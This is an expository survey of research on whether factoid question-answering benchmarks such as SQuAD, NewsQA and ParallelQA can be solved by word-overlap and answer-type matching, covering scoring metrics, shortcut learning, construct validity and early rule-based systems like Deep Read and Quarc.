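# Can factoid question-answering benchmarks be solved by surface pattern-matching?

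## Factoid questions, how answers are scored, and what a shortcut is

Question answering is the field that builds computer systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Jurafsky and Martin (2019), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that most of these systems focus on factoid questions, which they define as questions that can be answered with simple facts in short texts. For example, a factoid question might ask who founded a company, when a war ended or how tall a mountain is. Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers.

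Since the late 1990s, researchers have doubted that a high score shows a system understood what it read. In 2017 and 2018, studies by Soumya Wadhwa, Dirk Weissenborn, Saku Sugawara and others found that many questions in the standard benchmarks can be answered by methods much cruder than understanding.

Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from one such benchmark that a program with no grasp of English can answer. The passage is a short biography of the singer Beyoncé, and the question is "When did Beyoncé release Dangerously in Love?" The program can look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question, which is one containing "Beyoncé", "release" and the album's title. The word "when" calls for a time, and the only date in that sentence is 2003, which is correct. The passage also gives the singer's birth date, but in a different sentence, so the program ignores it. The program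 has used two clues: word overlap (the words that the question and sentence share) and answer type (the kind of thing the question asks for). Here, a matching program means a system that uses only these two clues. Sometimes one clue is enough. If a passage about Mount Everest contains only one measurement, its height, a program can answer "How tall is Mt. Everest?" by returning that measurement.

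### Three settings, four benchmarks

Researchers put factoid questions to systems in three settings. In extractive question answering, the system receives a passage with the question and answers by copying a span of words from the passage. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and must first find a suitable text, in Wikipedia or on the web. In closed-book question answering, it has no text to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the open-domain setting to an open-book exam and the closed-book setting to an exam for which the student has memorised the material.

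The same questions can be used in more than one setting, so a score means little unless one knows which setting produced it. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports tests of the nanochat family of language models on two of the benchmarks described below, with and without a passage. The larger models did better without a passage than the smaller ones. All the models improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer, and on one benchmark they did better still with the paragraph for which the question was originally written. Word matching is a concern mainly when the model is given a passage, while the corresponding concern in the closed-book setting is memorisation.

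Four benchmarks come up again and again in this literature. They differ in who wrote the questions and in what the writers could see.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is the benchmark most often criticized for rewarding word matching. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) write up to five questions on each Wikipedia paragraph, with the paragraph in view, and mark the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions. A little over half of the answers are dates, other numbers or proper names. The rest are mostly ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage", where knowing the answer type helps much less.

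Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) collected 119,633 questions on CNN articles for *NewsQA*. The question writers saw only an article's headline and summary points. Other workers then looked for the answer in the full article, and could report that it didn't contain one.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) goes further in separating questions from texts. Trivia enthusiasts wrote its roughly 95,000 questions for quizzes, with no passage in front of them. The team afterwards gathered web pages and Wikipedia articles and kept those in which the answer appeared. A document can contain the right words without supporting the answer. When the team checked, the documents answered about 80 percent of the questions in the Wikipedia portion and 75 percent in the web portion.

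Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real queries of eight words or more, which people had typed into Google to find something out rather than to write questions about a text. They gave an annotator each query and a Wikipedia page from its search results. The annotator marked a passage that answered the query and, where possible, a short answer within that passage. Only 36 percent of the queries received a short answer or a yes or no.

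People who write a question with a sentence in front of them tend to reuse its words. The SQuAD team anticipated this, so it asked its question writers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged that the writers still often borrowed wording from the paragraph.

### Exact match and F1

The two most common scores are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, which typically means converting to lower case and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for words the given answer shares with the reference, regardless of their order. Precision, P, is the fraction of words in the given answer that are shared, and recall, R, is the fraction of words in the reference that are shared. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If a question has several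 reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

Suppose the reference is "November 2014" and a system answers "in November 2014". Normalisation removes articles but not prepositions, so "in" remains, the strings differ, and exact match is 0. Two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × (2/3) × 1 ÷ (5/3), or 0.8.

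If the system instead answers "November 2013", which is wrong, exact match is again 0, but F1 is 0.5 because the answer and the reference each have two words and share one. The correct answer "April 15th" gets the same scores when the reference is "April 15", because neither metric accounts for which words matter.

This distorts results more for systems that compose their own answers than for systems that copy from the passage, which will often match the reference wording. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers from a closed-book model that exact match had counted as wrong. In 20 cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently, in another 20 the list of references lacked a correct answer, and 17 questions were unanswerable without knowing the date or article they referred to. Only 62 percent were real errors. Exact matching is still the norm. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean,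 Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3 percent used it at least in part.

The human scores reported alongside the machine scores have the same weakness. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the "human" answer and graded it against the other crowdworkers' answers, which gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the first release. The disagreements were mostly about whether to include nonessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". For version 1.1, Stanford's leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

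Systems passed that exact-match figure in January 2018 and the F1 figure in September of the same year. A second version of SQuAD added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, and systems took ten months, until March 2019, to pass the human score on it, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). By July 2021 the best entry on version 1.1 scored 90.6 EM and 95.7 F1. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) report that the machines lead by 8.3 points of exact match, but they think the human figure is probably too low, because it rests on one arbitrary worker's agreement with the others. The workers were also hurrying, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn where crowdworkers usually start and end a span, which a person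 who has never seen the data can't do.

Models have scored high on SQuAD for years, and those of 2026 are far more capable than the first ones to do so, but what the scores measure is still an open question.

### Shortcuts

The suspected problem is usually called a shortcut, a term from machine learning in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, knowing the hospital was enough for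 a fairly good guess.

Testing on more scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because the token predicts pneumonia in those scans too. Most benchmarks have the same problem. Their makers collect one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so any accidental regularity in the training set also appears in the test set.

A shortcut on a factoid benchmark is a rule that gives right answers on the benchmark but fails where the skill the benchmark is meant to test is really needed. Whether word matching counts as a shortcut depends on that skill. A matching program may be good enough for someone who only wants to extract dates from tidy encyclopedia prose, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark's score is supposed to measure reading comprehension.

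### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three different statements:

(a) A matching program can score well on the benchmark.

(b) A given model in fact answers by matching.

(c) A high score on the benchmark is therefore no evidence of understanding.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish (a) from (b) by separating the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the rule a model ends up using. Imagine a benchmark in which every passage is like "The Tarnbeck Bridge opened in 1932" and every question is like "When did the Tarnbeck Bridge open?" A matching program and a careful human reader would both get every item right. Claim (a) is true of this benchmark, but claim (b) is false of the reader, even though the reader's answers are identical to the program's.

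The original scores can't predict how the program and the reader will answer when the two differ, so one has to change the passage to tell them apart. Suppose the new passage is: "The Tarnbeck Bridge was due to open in 1932. Floods delayed it until 1934." The program picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returns 1932, while the reader answers 1934.

Something close to this has happened with real models in natural language inference, a related task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 70 percent of the time on a standard dataset, against 91 percent for a model that saw both sentences. Many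 items could evidently be answered without the premise, but these scores don't show whether the model that had the premise ignored it.

The researchers edited the context of 600 examples so that the correct label changed while the sentence that hinted at the original label stayed the same. For example, with the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. The models with full input mostly used the context, giving the new, correct label in 75 to 90 percent of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit and in 42 percent for the eighth. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and concluded that models with full input may still rely on such cues, depending on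 the task and the data, so claim (b) has to be checked for each model.

Claim (c) is about the test and not about any model. The technical term is construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. Evidence here works as it does anywhere else. A score favours "this model understands" over "this model matches words" only so far as a model that understands would be likelier to get it:

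odds after seeing the score = odds before × (chance of the score if the model understands ÷ chance of the score if it only matches)

On the bridge benchmark, both chances are close to 1, so the score barely changes the odds. The careful reader understands, so claim (b) is false for that reader, but claim (c) still holds because the benchmark can't show that understanding.

Real benchmarks are rarely so clean. Suppose a matching program answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 95. The model has then answered at least 35 questions that the program missed. Word overlap combined with answer type, as that program uses them, does not explain those answers, though a subtler shortcut might. The model's score is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still some evidence. The closer a matching program can come to that score, the weaker the evidence is, so it is worth building one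 and measuring how well it does.

Few people who publish benchmarks supply that kind of information. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Still, one can doubt a benchmark without having a low opinion of the models. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues from experiments with invented languages that language models do work with meaning, but also warns that many benchmarks do not show that success on them requires the ability they are named for.

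## Measuring how often shared words point to the answer

A matching program first chooses a sentence by word overlap, and this step can be tested on its own. The test ranks the sentences of each passage by their overlap with the question and counts how often the top-ranked sentence contains the reference answer. It requires no model training, and an ordinary laptop can process thousands of questions in minutes.

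### Scoring the overlap

A plain count of shared words favours long sentences, because they contain more words of every kind. Jaccard similarity corrects for this. It divides the number of different words that the question and the sentence share by the number of different words in the two together:

J(Q, S) = |Q ∩ S| ÷ |Q ∪ S|

Here Q is the set of words in the question and S is the set of words in the sentence. The score is 0 if the two sets share no words and 1 if they are identical.

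Jaccard gives "the" as much weight as a rare name. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting from search engines, gives a shared word more weight the fewer texts it appears in. For this test, each sentence counts as a text. BM25, another search-engine formula, also gives rare words more weight, but each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the last, and sentences that are longer than average have their scores reduced.

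Suppose the question is "Who designed the Tarnbeck Bridge?" and the passage has three sentences:

| Sentence | Shared words | Jaccard | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarnbeck Bridge crosses a narrow river. | the, Tarnbeck, bridge | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Ellen Marsh, an engineer from Leeds, designed the bridge in 1928. | designed, the, bridge | 3/13 = 0.23 | 1.91 |
| Tarnbeck held a fair when it opened. | Tarnbeck | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0.41 |

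The question has five different words and the sentence about the river has seven. They share three, so there are nine different words in all and the Jaccard similarity is 3/9. The sentence about Ellen Marsh also shares three words with the question, but it is longer and so scores lower. Jaccard similarity therefore ranks the wrong sentence first.

The TF-IDF column uses a simple version of TF-IDF that Trischler and colleagues call inverse sentence frequency. Each shared word adds the natural log of N/n to the score, where N is the number of sentences and n is the number that contain the word. "The", "Tarnbeck" and "bridge" each appear in two of the three sentences and add 0.41 apiece. "Designed" appears in only one and adds 1.10, which is enough to give the right sentence the highest score.

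### Results on SQuAD and NewsQA

In *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018) ran all three measures on SQuAD, NewsQA and ParallelQA, a small question set they designed to defeat word matching. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked sentence contained the answer.

| Benchmark | Jaccard | TF-IDF | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.28 | 81.32 | 74.26 |
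| NewsQA | 38.11 | 51.86 | 43.45 |
| ParallelQA | 27.45 | 31.37 | 27.45 |

Two other teams got almost the same result for SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues found the right sentence for 79.4 percent of questions. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports 81.2 percent, using a form of TF-IDF that also counts short sequences of words. On NewsQA the two teams got 35.4 and 49.8 percent, so the choice of formula matters more there.

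These percentages are easier to interpret when compared with random guessing. A SQuAD passage has about five sentences, so a random pick would find the answer roughly one time in five, and word overlap does four times as well. NewsQA articles are longer, averaging 20 sentences by Min and colleagues' count and about 30 by Trischler and colleagues'. A random pick there would succeed only 3 to 5 percent of the time, so Jaccard's 38 percent is about eight to eleven times the chance rate. Relative to chance, shared words help more on NewsQA than on SQuAD, even though they lead to the answer less often.

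The lower figure for NewsQA is mainly due to something other than article length. Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article into passages averaging 40 sentences, longer than the news articles. Word overlap still identified the right sentence 71 percent of the time, twice the rate on NewsQA. Joining paragraphs may have raised SQuAD's figure a little, since neighbouring paragraphs tend to cover different topics, whereas a news story repeatedly mentions the same people and events. But a gap that large probably has a lot to do with the question writers, who saw the paragraph for SQuAD but only a headline and summary for NewsQA.

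Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions from each benchmark by hand and found that the important words of the question exactly matched the words around the answer in only 39.8 percent of the SQuAD questions and 32.7 percent of the NewsQA ones. So the 79 percent is much higher than the share of SQuAD questions that copy the text. In another 34.3 percent of the SQuAD questions, a single sentence entailed or paraphrased the question. A paraphrase usually keeps a name or two, which is often enough to pick out the right sentence when there are only four others.

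The test also counts a hit when the top-ranked sentence contains the answer but doesn't answer the question, which can happen when a short answer such as "1928" occurs in several sentences of a passage. Anyone who runs the test on a new benchmark, as Saku Sugawara's group did with similar overlap counts on twelve datasets, would do well to read a sample of the hits.

### ParallelQA

Wadhwa and colleagues wanted questions that no single sentence would answer. They picked 20 news articles at random from CNN and the Daily Mail and looked up the Wikipedia pages of the people and things each article mentioned most. They cut those pages into passages of at most 500 words and made 15 pairs, each matching an article with a passage similar in vocabulary and topic. Fifteen annotators then wrote questions about the pairs, and the final set has 51 questions. Answering them requires working out whom or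 what a description refers to, which Wadhwa and colleagues call referential inference.

One of them asks who "the first man to win 14 Grand Slam singles titles" lost to in the Queen's Club tournament. The Wikipedia passage identifies this man as Pete Sampras, and in the news report, Todd Martin beats Sampras in the final. The question shares ten different words with the Wikipedia sentence about the titles and only six with the news sentence about the match. A program that picks the sentence with the most shared words therefore chooses the Wikipedia sentence, which doesn't mention Martin.

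Some questions work less well. One asks which of two Malawian parties, the MCP or the UDF, won, and a program that picked one of the two names in the question at random would be right half the time. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that some questions need only one of the two passages.

BiDAF, DrQA and R-Net, three neural networks from 2016 and 2017 trained on SQuAD, had F1 scores between 77 and 80 and exact match scores between 68 and 71 on that benchmark. On ParallelQA, their F1 scores fell to between 43 and 50 and their exact match scores to between 35 and 41. The ParallelQA paper concludes that the models overfit to word patterns instead of generalising.

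The best model, R-Net, got 21 of the 51 questions exactly right, or 41 percent, but with so few questions the sampling error is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow on small benchmarks, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays reliable on small samples. The 95 percent Wilson interval for R-Net's score runs from about 29 to 55 percent.

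Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 51 questions as independent. Each pair of passages has three or four questions, and a model that misreads a passage may miss all of them. If answers within a pair had a correlation of 0.2, for instance, the 51 questions would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 26 to 58 percent. R-Net's 71 percent on SQuAD is still well above that range, so the drop is real, though its size is uncertain. The three models' scores on ParallelQA, with 18, 20 and 21 correct answers, are too close to rank them.

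The cause of the drop is harder to establish. ParallelQA requires more inference than SQuAD, but it also has longer passages, a mixture of news and encyclopedia prose, two texts joined together and different question writers. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, give some idea of how much a change of text alone can lower scores. They repeated SQuAD's question-writing procedure on other kinds of text, kept the passages at SQuAD's length and tested more than 100 models. On New York Times articles, F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points, compared with the 29 to 35 points that the three models lost on ParallelQA, so news style alone is unlikely to explain the ParallelQA losses. But the average loss was 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews,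 and the team could not explain these losses by the kind of reasoning the questions required. A large drop on unfamiliar text is therefore weak evidence that the new questions need more inference.

Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions from each of their test sets themselves, and lost no more than 3 points of F1 on any of the unfamiliar kinds of text. ParallelQA has no such human score. Some of its questions may be unclear, or have several acceptable answers when the reference lists only one, and there is no way to tell how many points the models lost as a result.

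The wrong answers are better evidence of matching than the scores are. Wadhwa and colleagues went through them by hand and found that, for all three models, the largest group came from sentences that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. In one ParallelQA example, the question asks who went to Bosnia as envoy of the world's "most powerful intergovernmental organisation". The models answered with the UN, which the passage describes in almost the same words, instead of the envoy, Yasushi Akashi. The other errors were answers that started or ended in the wrong place, missed inferences (such as that if A beat B, then B lost to A) and answers of the wrong type. Wadhwa and colleagues had only 30 to 33 wrong answers per model to inspect, but Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found the same weakness in 2017 by adding misleading sentences to SQuAD passages.

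### Finding the sentence is not finding the answer

Overlap finds the right SQuAD sentence four times in five, but a matching program may answer fewer questions than that correctly because it must also pick the answer out of the sentence. A sentence of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 spans, so in the 11-word sentence about Ellen Marsh, the program has to pick her name from 66 spans.

In *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) measured both steps for five systems on 10,570 SQuAD questions. Four are neural networks. The fifth is the logistic regression model that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the benchmark, an older statistical method that scores each candidate phrase by adding up weighted features. The last column is exact match divided by sentence accuracy, which is roughly how often a system that found the right sentence also gave the exact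 answer.

| System | Right sentence (%) | EM (%) | F1 (%) | EM ÷ right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.30 | 40.14 | 50.98 | 0.48 |
| DrQA | 92.40 | 66.00 | 76.28 | 0.71 |
| BiDAF | 91.05 | 67.67 | 77.31 | 0.74 |
| R-Net | 92.37 | 70.12 | 78.94 | 0.76 |
| DocQA | 93.77 | 71.60 | 80.78 | 0.76 |

Logistic regression finds the right sentence about as often as TF-IDF does, but gives the exact answer to only 40 percent of the questions. It also uses more than word matching. Most of its 180 million features record either which question words go with which words near the answer or the grammatical links between them. When Rajpurkar and colleagues removed both groups of features, F1 fell from 51.0 to 35.8.

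They also tried a program that relies much more on word overlap alone. It takes the candidate phrases from the sentence with the highest overlap and chooses among them by overlap in a moving window of words. Its exact match score was 13 percent. Both programs could choose only phrases that a grammar parser had marked as units, which include 77 percent of the correct answers, so neither could have scored above 77 percent. That limit explains only a small part of the gap between finding the right answer 13 percent of the time and finding the right sentence about 80 percent of the time. The overlap program ignores answer type, the clue that Dirk Weissenborn's group added in 2017.

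Sentence accuracy alone is a poor measure of how many questions a matching program can answer. It is more useful as a warning that a benchmark requires little reading beyond one sentence. On SQuAD, it shows that the hard part is choosing a phrase from that sentence. Min and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading 50 SQuAD questions. They found that a person could answer 92 percent of the answerable ones from a single sentence.

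For the neural networks, much of the remaining gap between finding the right sentence and giving the right answer appears to come from strict scoring. When Min and colleagues gave two such models only the sentence that contained the answer, exact match rose only from 71.0 to 74.9 for one and from 74.5 to 76.0 for the other. Of 50 answers from the stronger model that still counted as wrong, 58 percent were correct but worded differently from the reference. If that sample is typical, the model answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly once it had the right sentence.

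Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg took 100 wrong answers from each system and sorted them into eight categories. Three concern the boundaries of the answer:

- the answer is too long
- the answer is too short
- the answer is really correct, but includes or omits something such as a unit ("soft correct")

The other five concern inference:

- the answer requires combining several sentences
- the question paraphrases the text
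- the passage contains several things of the same type, and the system picks the wrong one
- the question requires outside knowledge
- the system misses some other inference

The confusion between things of the same type is clearest when matching words is not enough to pick out the answer. One passage says that Honda, Toyota and Nissan set up luxury divisions, "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti, respectively". Asked to name a luxury division of Toyota, a system answered "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti". It had found the right sentence and the right type of answer, but choosing Lexus requires pairing each company with the division in the same position in the second list. The answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.4 on F1.

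The mix of errors varied with the system's design. BiDAF and DocQA made many boundary errors, while almost 20 percent of R-Net's errors were missed inferences. DrQA failed most often on paraphrases. One of its inputs marks every passage word that also appears in the question, and Wadhwa and colleagues think this input explains the failures. That is some evidence that DrQA itself relied on matching, which the benchmark-wide overlap figures could not have shown.

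Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured how much the grammatical structure of each question differed from that of the sentence containing its answer. Logistic regression's scores fell as this difference grew, while human scores stayed level. The researchers suggested that the size of this decline could help show whether a model generalises in the right way.

### Do these studies show that matching answers "who, what, when, where" questions?

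Neither of the two Wadhwa papers breaks down results by question word, so neither shows that word matching is enough for questions that begin with "who", "what", "when" or "where", though people often summarise this research that way. The ParallelQA paper reports overall scores and sorts errors into categories. The comparison of five systems breaks errors down by the length of the passage, the question and the answer. Long passages were hardly harder than short ones, and errors became more common as answers grew to about seven words, then slightly less common beyond that.

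The closest figures in the original SQuAD paper are for answer types. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that logistic regression had an F1 of 72.1 when the answer was a date, 62.5 for other numbers, 56.2 for people, 55.4 for places, 46.5 for ordinary noun phrases and 31.2 for verb phrases. They suggest that dates and numbers are easiest because a passage usually contains only a few of them. By this measure, "when" questions are much easier than the average of 51.0, but "who" and "where" questions are only slightly easier.

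*Bend but Don't Break* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019), a later study from the same Carnegie Mellon group, did look at question words. They trained four neural models on SQuAD and estimated how various features of a question changed the odds of an exact match. "When" in the question multiplied the odds by 2.9 to 4.1, depending on the model, "how many" by 2.6 to 3.3, and "who" by 2.1 to 2.8. The paper's main results include no figure for "what" or "where".

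These multipliers apply to odds, so they raise the probability by less than their size suggests. If a model has a 75 percent chance of answering a question correctly, its odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 12 to 1, or a chance of about 92 percent.

Each increase of 0.1 in the Jaccard similarity between the question and the answer sentence, a measure of word overlap, also raised the odds of a correct answer by 31 to 37 percent. Sentence length may explain some of this effect, because short sentences tend to have higher Jaccard scores and contain fewer phrases to choose from. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, Pugaliya and colleagues found no significant effect of the question word, probably because knowing the answer type rules out fewer candidates there.

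A passage with only one date makes a "when" question easier for a careful reader too, so none of this shows that the four models answered such questions by matching. The crowdworkers who answered SQuAD questions also did better on dates (F1 of 93.9) than on verb phrases (82.4), although the difference was much smaller than for logistic regression.

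## Building a matching program and seeing which questions it answers

To test whether pattern-matching can answer "who", "what", "when" and "where" questions, one can write a program that does little else and count its correct answers for each question word. The most direct counts are more than 25 years old and come from reading tests for American children in grades 3 to 6. Each test has a short story written like a news report, followed by five questions, one each for who, what, when, where and why.

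In *Deep Read*, Hirschman, Light and colleagues (1999) collected about 120 of these tests and set aside half of them, containing 300 questions, for scoring. Their program, also called Deep Read, treats the question and each sentence of the story as sets of words and returns the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It also adds labels for answer type. A "who" question gets the extra word PERSON, and so does every sentence that names a person, so the label counts as one more shared word. The program labels places and times in the same way.

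One story, about the Library of Congress, comes with the question "Who gave books to the new library?" The answer is in a sentence about how Thomas Jefferson helped to start the new library by "giving it 6,457 of his books". Apart from common words such as "the" and "to", this sentence shares only "books" with the question, because the library appears there as "it". Another sentence, about copies of books in the library, shares two words. Reducing "gave" and "giving" to "give" ties the two sentences, and the PERSON label then breaks the tie in favor of the one about Jefferson.

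Plain word matching found an acceptable sentence for 28 percent of the questions. The labels and other refinements raised this to 33 percent, or 36 percent when people tagged the names by hand. Picking a sentence at random would succeed 4 or 5 percent of the time. "Why" questions were the hardest, with a success rate of around 20 percent.

### Different rules for different question words

*A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests* (Riloff and Thelen, 2000) used the same tests for a program called Quarc, which has separate hand-written rules for each question word. Quarc gives a sentence 6 points for each verb it shares with the question and 3 for each other shared word, ignoring very common words. The rules then add points for signs of the right kind of answer. The table shows the main ones, with the percentage of questions for which Quarc returned a sentence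 that a human judge had marked as right.

| Question | Main extra points for a sentence | Right sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| When | 4 for a time expression (most sentences without one score nothing, even for shared words) | 55 |
| Where | 6 for a place name, 4 for a preposition such as "in" or "near" | 47 |
| Who | 4 for a name or a word such as "writer", and 6 more for a name if the question contains none | 41 |
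| What | 20 for "name", "call" or "known" if the question contains "name" | 28 |
| Why | 3 for the sentence with the best word match, 3 for the one before it, 4 for the one after it, 4 for "so" or "because" | 28 |

Quarc can also answer "when" and "where" questions with the story's dateline. A story about the opening of an Egyptian tomb starts with "(EGYPT, 1951)" and has the question "When did this story happen?" The dateline gets 4 points because the question contains "happen", 20 for "this" and 20 for "story". Its total of 44 is easily the highest score, and it is the correct answer.

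The same story has the question "Where was the 10-foot-thick door found?" The answer is 130 feet below the earth, but the sentence containing that answer refers to the door only as "it", and so shares no words with the question if "10-foot-thick" counts as one word. That sentence can score at most 4 points, for "below". A sentence about the dead king, "His home was in Egypt", also shares no words with the question, but scores 10 points for "in" and "Egypt". A sentence about jewels found in the tomb scores 10 as well. Quarc breaks ties by taking the earlier sentence, so these rules lead it to answer with the king's home.

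Quarc correctly answered 102 of the 240 "who, what, when and where" questions, or 42.5 percent. Word matching alone, without the special rules, found the right sentence for 27 percent of all 300 questions. The popular claim that matching can answer these four kinds of factoid question therefore held for fewer than half of them in these tests. "What" questions were no easier than "why" questions, which Riloff and Thelen attribute to the variety of things that "what" can ask for.

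The ranking of the question words by score is uncertain. With about 60 questions of each kind, sampling error is about 12 points either way, enough to cover the difference between "when" and "who". The ranking also depends on the answer key. When a program marked the acceptable sentences by counting words in the publisher's answers, Quarc's score dropped to 28 percent on "when" questions and rose to 49 percent on "who" questions. Riloff and Thelen considered the human key more reliable.

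### From a sentence to a phrase

Deep Read and Quarc return whole sentences. In *Analyses for elucidating current question answering technology*, Light, Mann and colleagues (2001) worked out how much harder it is to return the answer itself. They imagined a system that has the right sentence, knows the type of answer required and recognises every phrase of that type, but has no way to choose between two such phrases. Given the question "When was Fred Smith born?" and the sentence "Fred Smith lived from 1823 to 1897", it would have to pick one of the two years at random.

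This system would be right only 61 percent of the time on 186 questions about Canadian news stories for children, and 59 percent of the time on 165 questions from TREC, an annual contest for systems that search large text collections. It would do better on times (75 and 78 percent) and people's names (83 and 72 percent), because a sentence often contains only one time or one name. On questions whose answer is a noun phrase of no particular type, it would be right between 25 and 33 percent of the time.

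Word matching also limits how often a program can find the right sentence. Suppose the right sentence shares "bridge" with the question and a wrong one shares "bridge" and "designed". However much weight each word gets, the wrong sentence will score higher. Light and colleagues found that overlaps like this made it impossible to pick the right sentence for 21 percent of the questions on the children's stories and 35 percent of the TREC questions. With the best possible weights and random choices between tied sentences, a program would find the right sentence in the children's stories 73 percent of the time. Multiplying that by the 61 percent for choosing the phrase gives roughly 44 percent for both steps, if difficulty at one step is unrelated to difficulty at the other.

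The way past the coin toss is to look at where in the sentence the question's words are.

### Adding a type score to a context score

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, state the idea as a heuristic: choose a span of the expected answer type that has many of the question's words around it. Their simplest program scores every span of up to ten words by adding two numbers:

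score(span) = type score(span) + context score(span)

For the type score, the program takes the question word, such as "who" or "how many", or the first noun phrase after "what" or "which", as in "what year". A small neural network compares this with the words in the span and the five words on either side. The network learns from the training questions which spans suit which question words, whereas Riloff and Thelen gave Quarc lists of dates and names.

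The context score depends on what Weissenborn and colleagues call the word-in-question feature. Its basic form is 1 for a passage word that also appears in the question and 0 otherwise. A weighted form gives more weight to words that are rarer in the passage and allows for related words. If only exact matches counted, the weighted value would be the number of times the word occurs in the question divided by the number of times it occurs in the passage, so a word that occurs once in the question and four times in the passage would count for a quarter each time. The program averages both forms over the nearest 5, 10 and 20 words, separately for the left and right of the span. It then multiplies each of the 12 averages by a learned weight and adds up the results.

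Their example is the SQuAD question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building took place in many palaces and churches, and names "Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)" among the best examples. A person would connect the opening statement about building with the list, but the heuristic can find the answer without doing so. "When" calls for a time, which leaves three candidates, and the heuristic picks the last because it comes directly after the church's name.

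The middle date is also close to the name, with only "and" between them, so counting the question words within five words on both sides would not separate the two dates. But the program weights words on the left and right separately, so it can learn that a date in brackets usually belongs to whatever comes before it.

The heuristic fails on the question "On what date was the record low temperature in Fresno?" The passage gives July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both are dates, and both have words from the question nearby: "temperature" and "Fresno" for the first, "record" and "low" for the second. A reader can tell from the word "while" between the clauses which date goes with which record, but that word doesn't affect either score. FastQA, a stronger network by the same team, incorrectly returned the 1905 date.

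### What the programs score on SQuAD and NewsQA

The table compares the Weissenborn programs to those Rajpurkar and colleagues published with SQuAD. The simplest program appears as "bag of words", the usual name for methods that mostly ignore word order. All figures are for the development set, the part of a benchmark that researchers use for their own checks.

| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.1 | 4.1 |
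| Sliding window (word overlap only) | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Logistic regression | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| Bag of words (type + context) | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| FastQA | 67.8 | 76.3 |
| Human | 80.3 | 90.5 |

On the separate test set, FastQA's F1 was 77.1 and humans scored 86.8. The bag-of-words program did better than logistic regression, and its F1 was nearly three times that of the sliding window. Its average F1 was 56.2, so it got at least part of the answer for more than half of the questions, but it gave the exact answer for only 43.8 percent.

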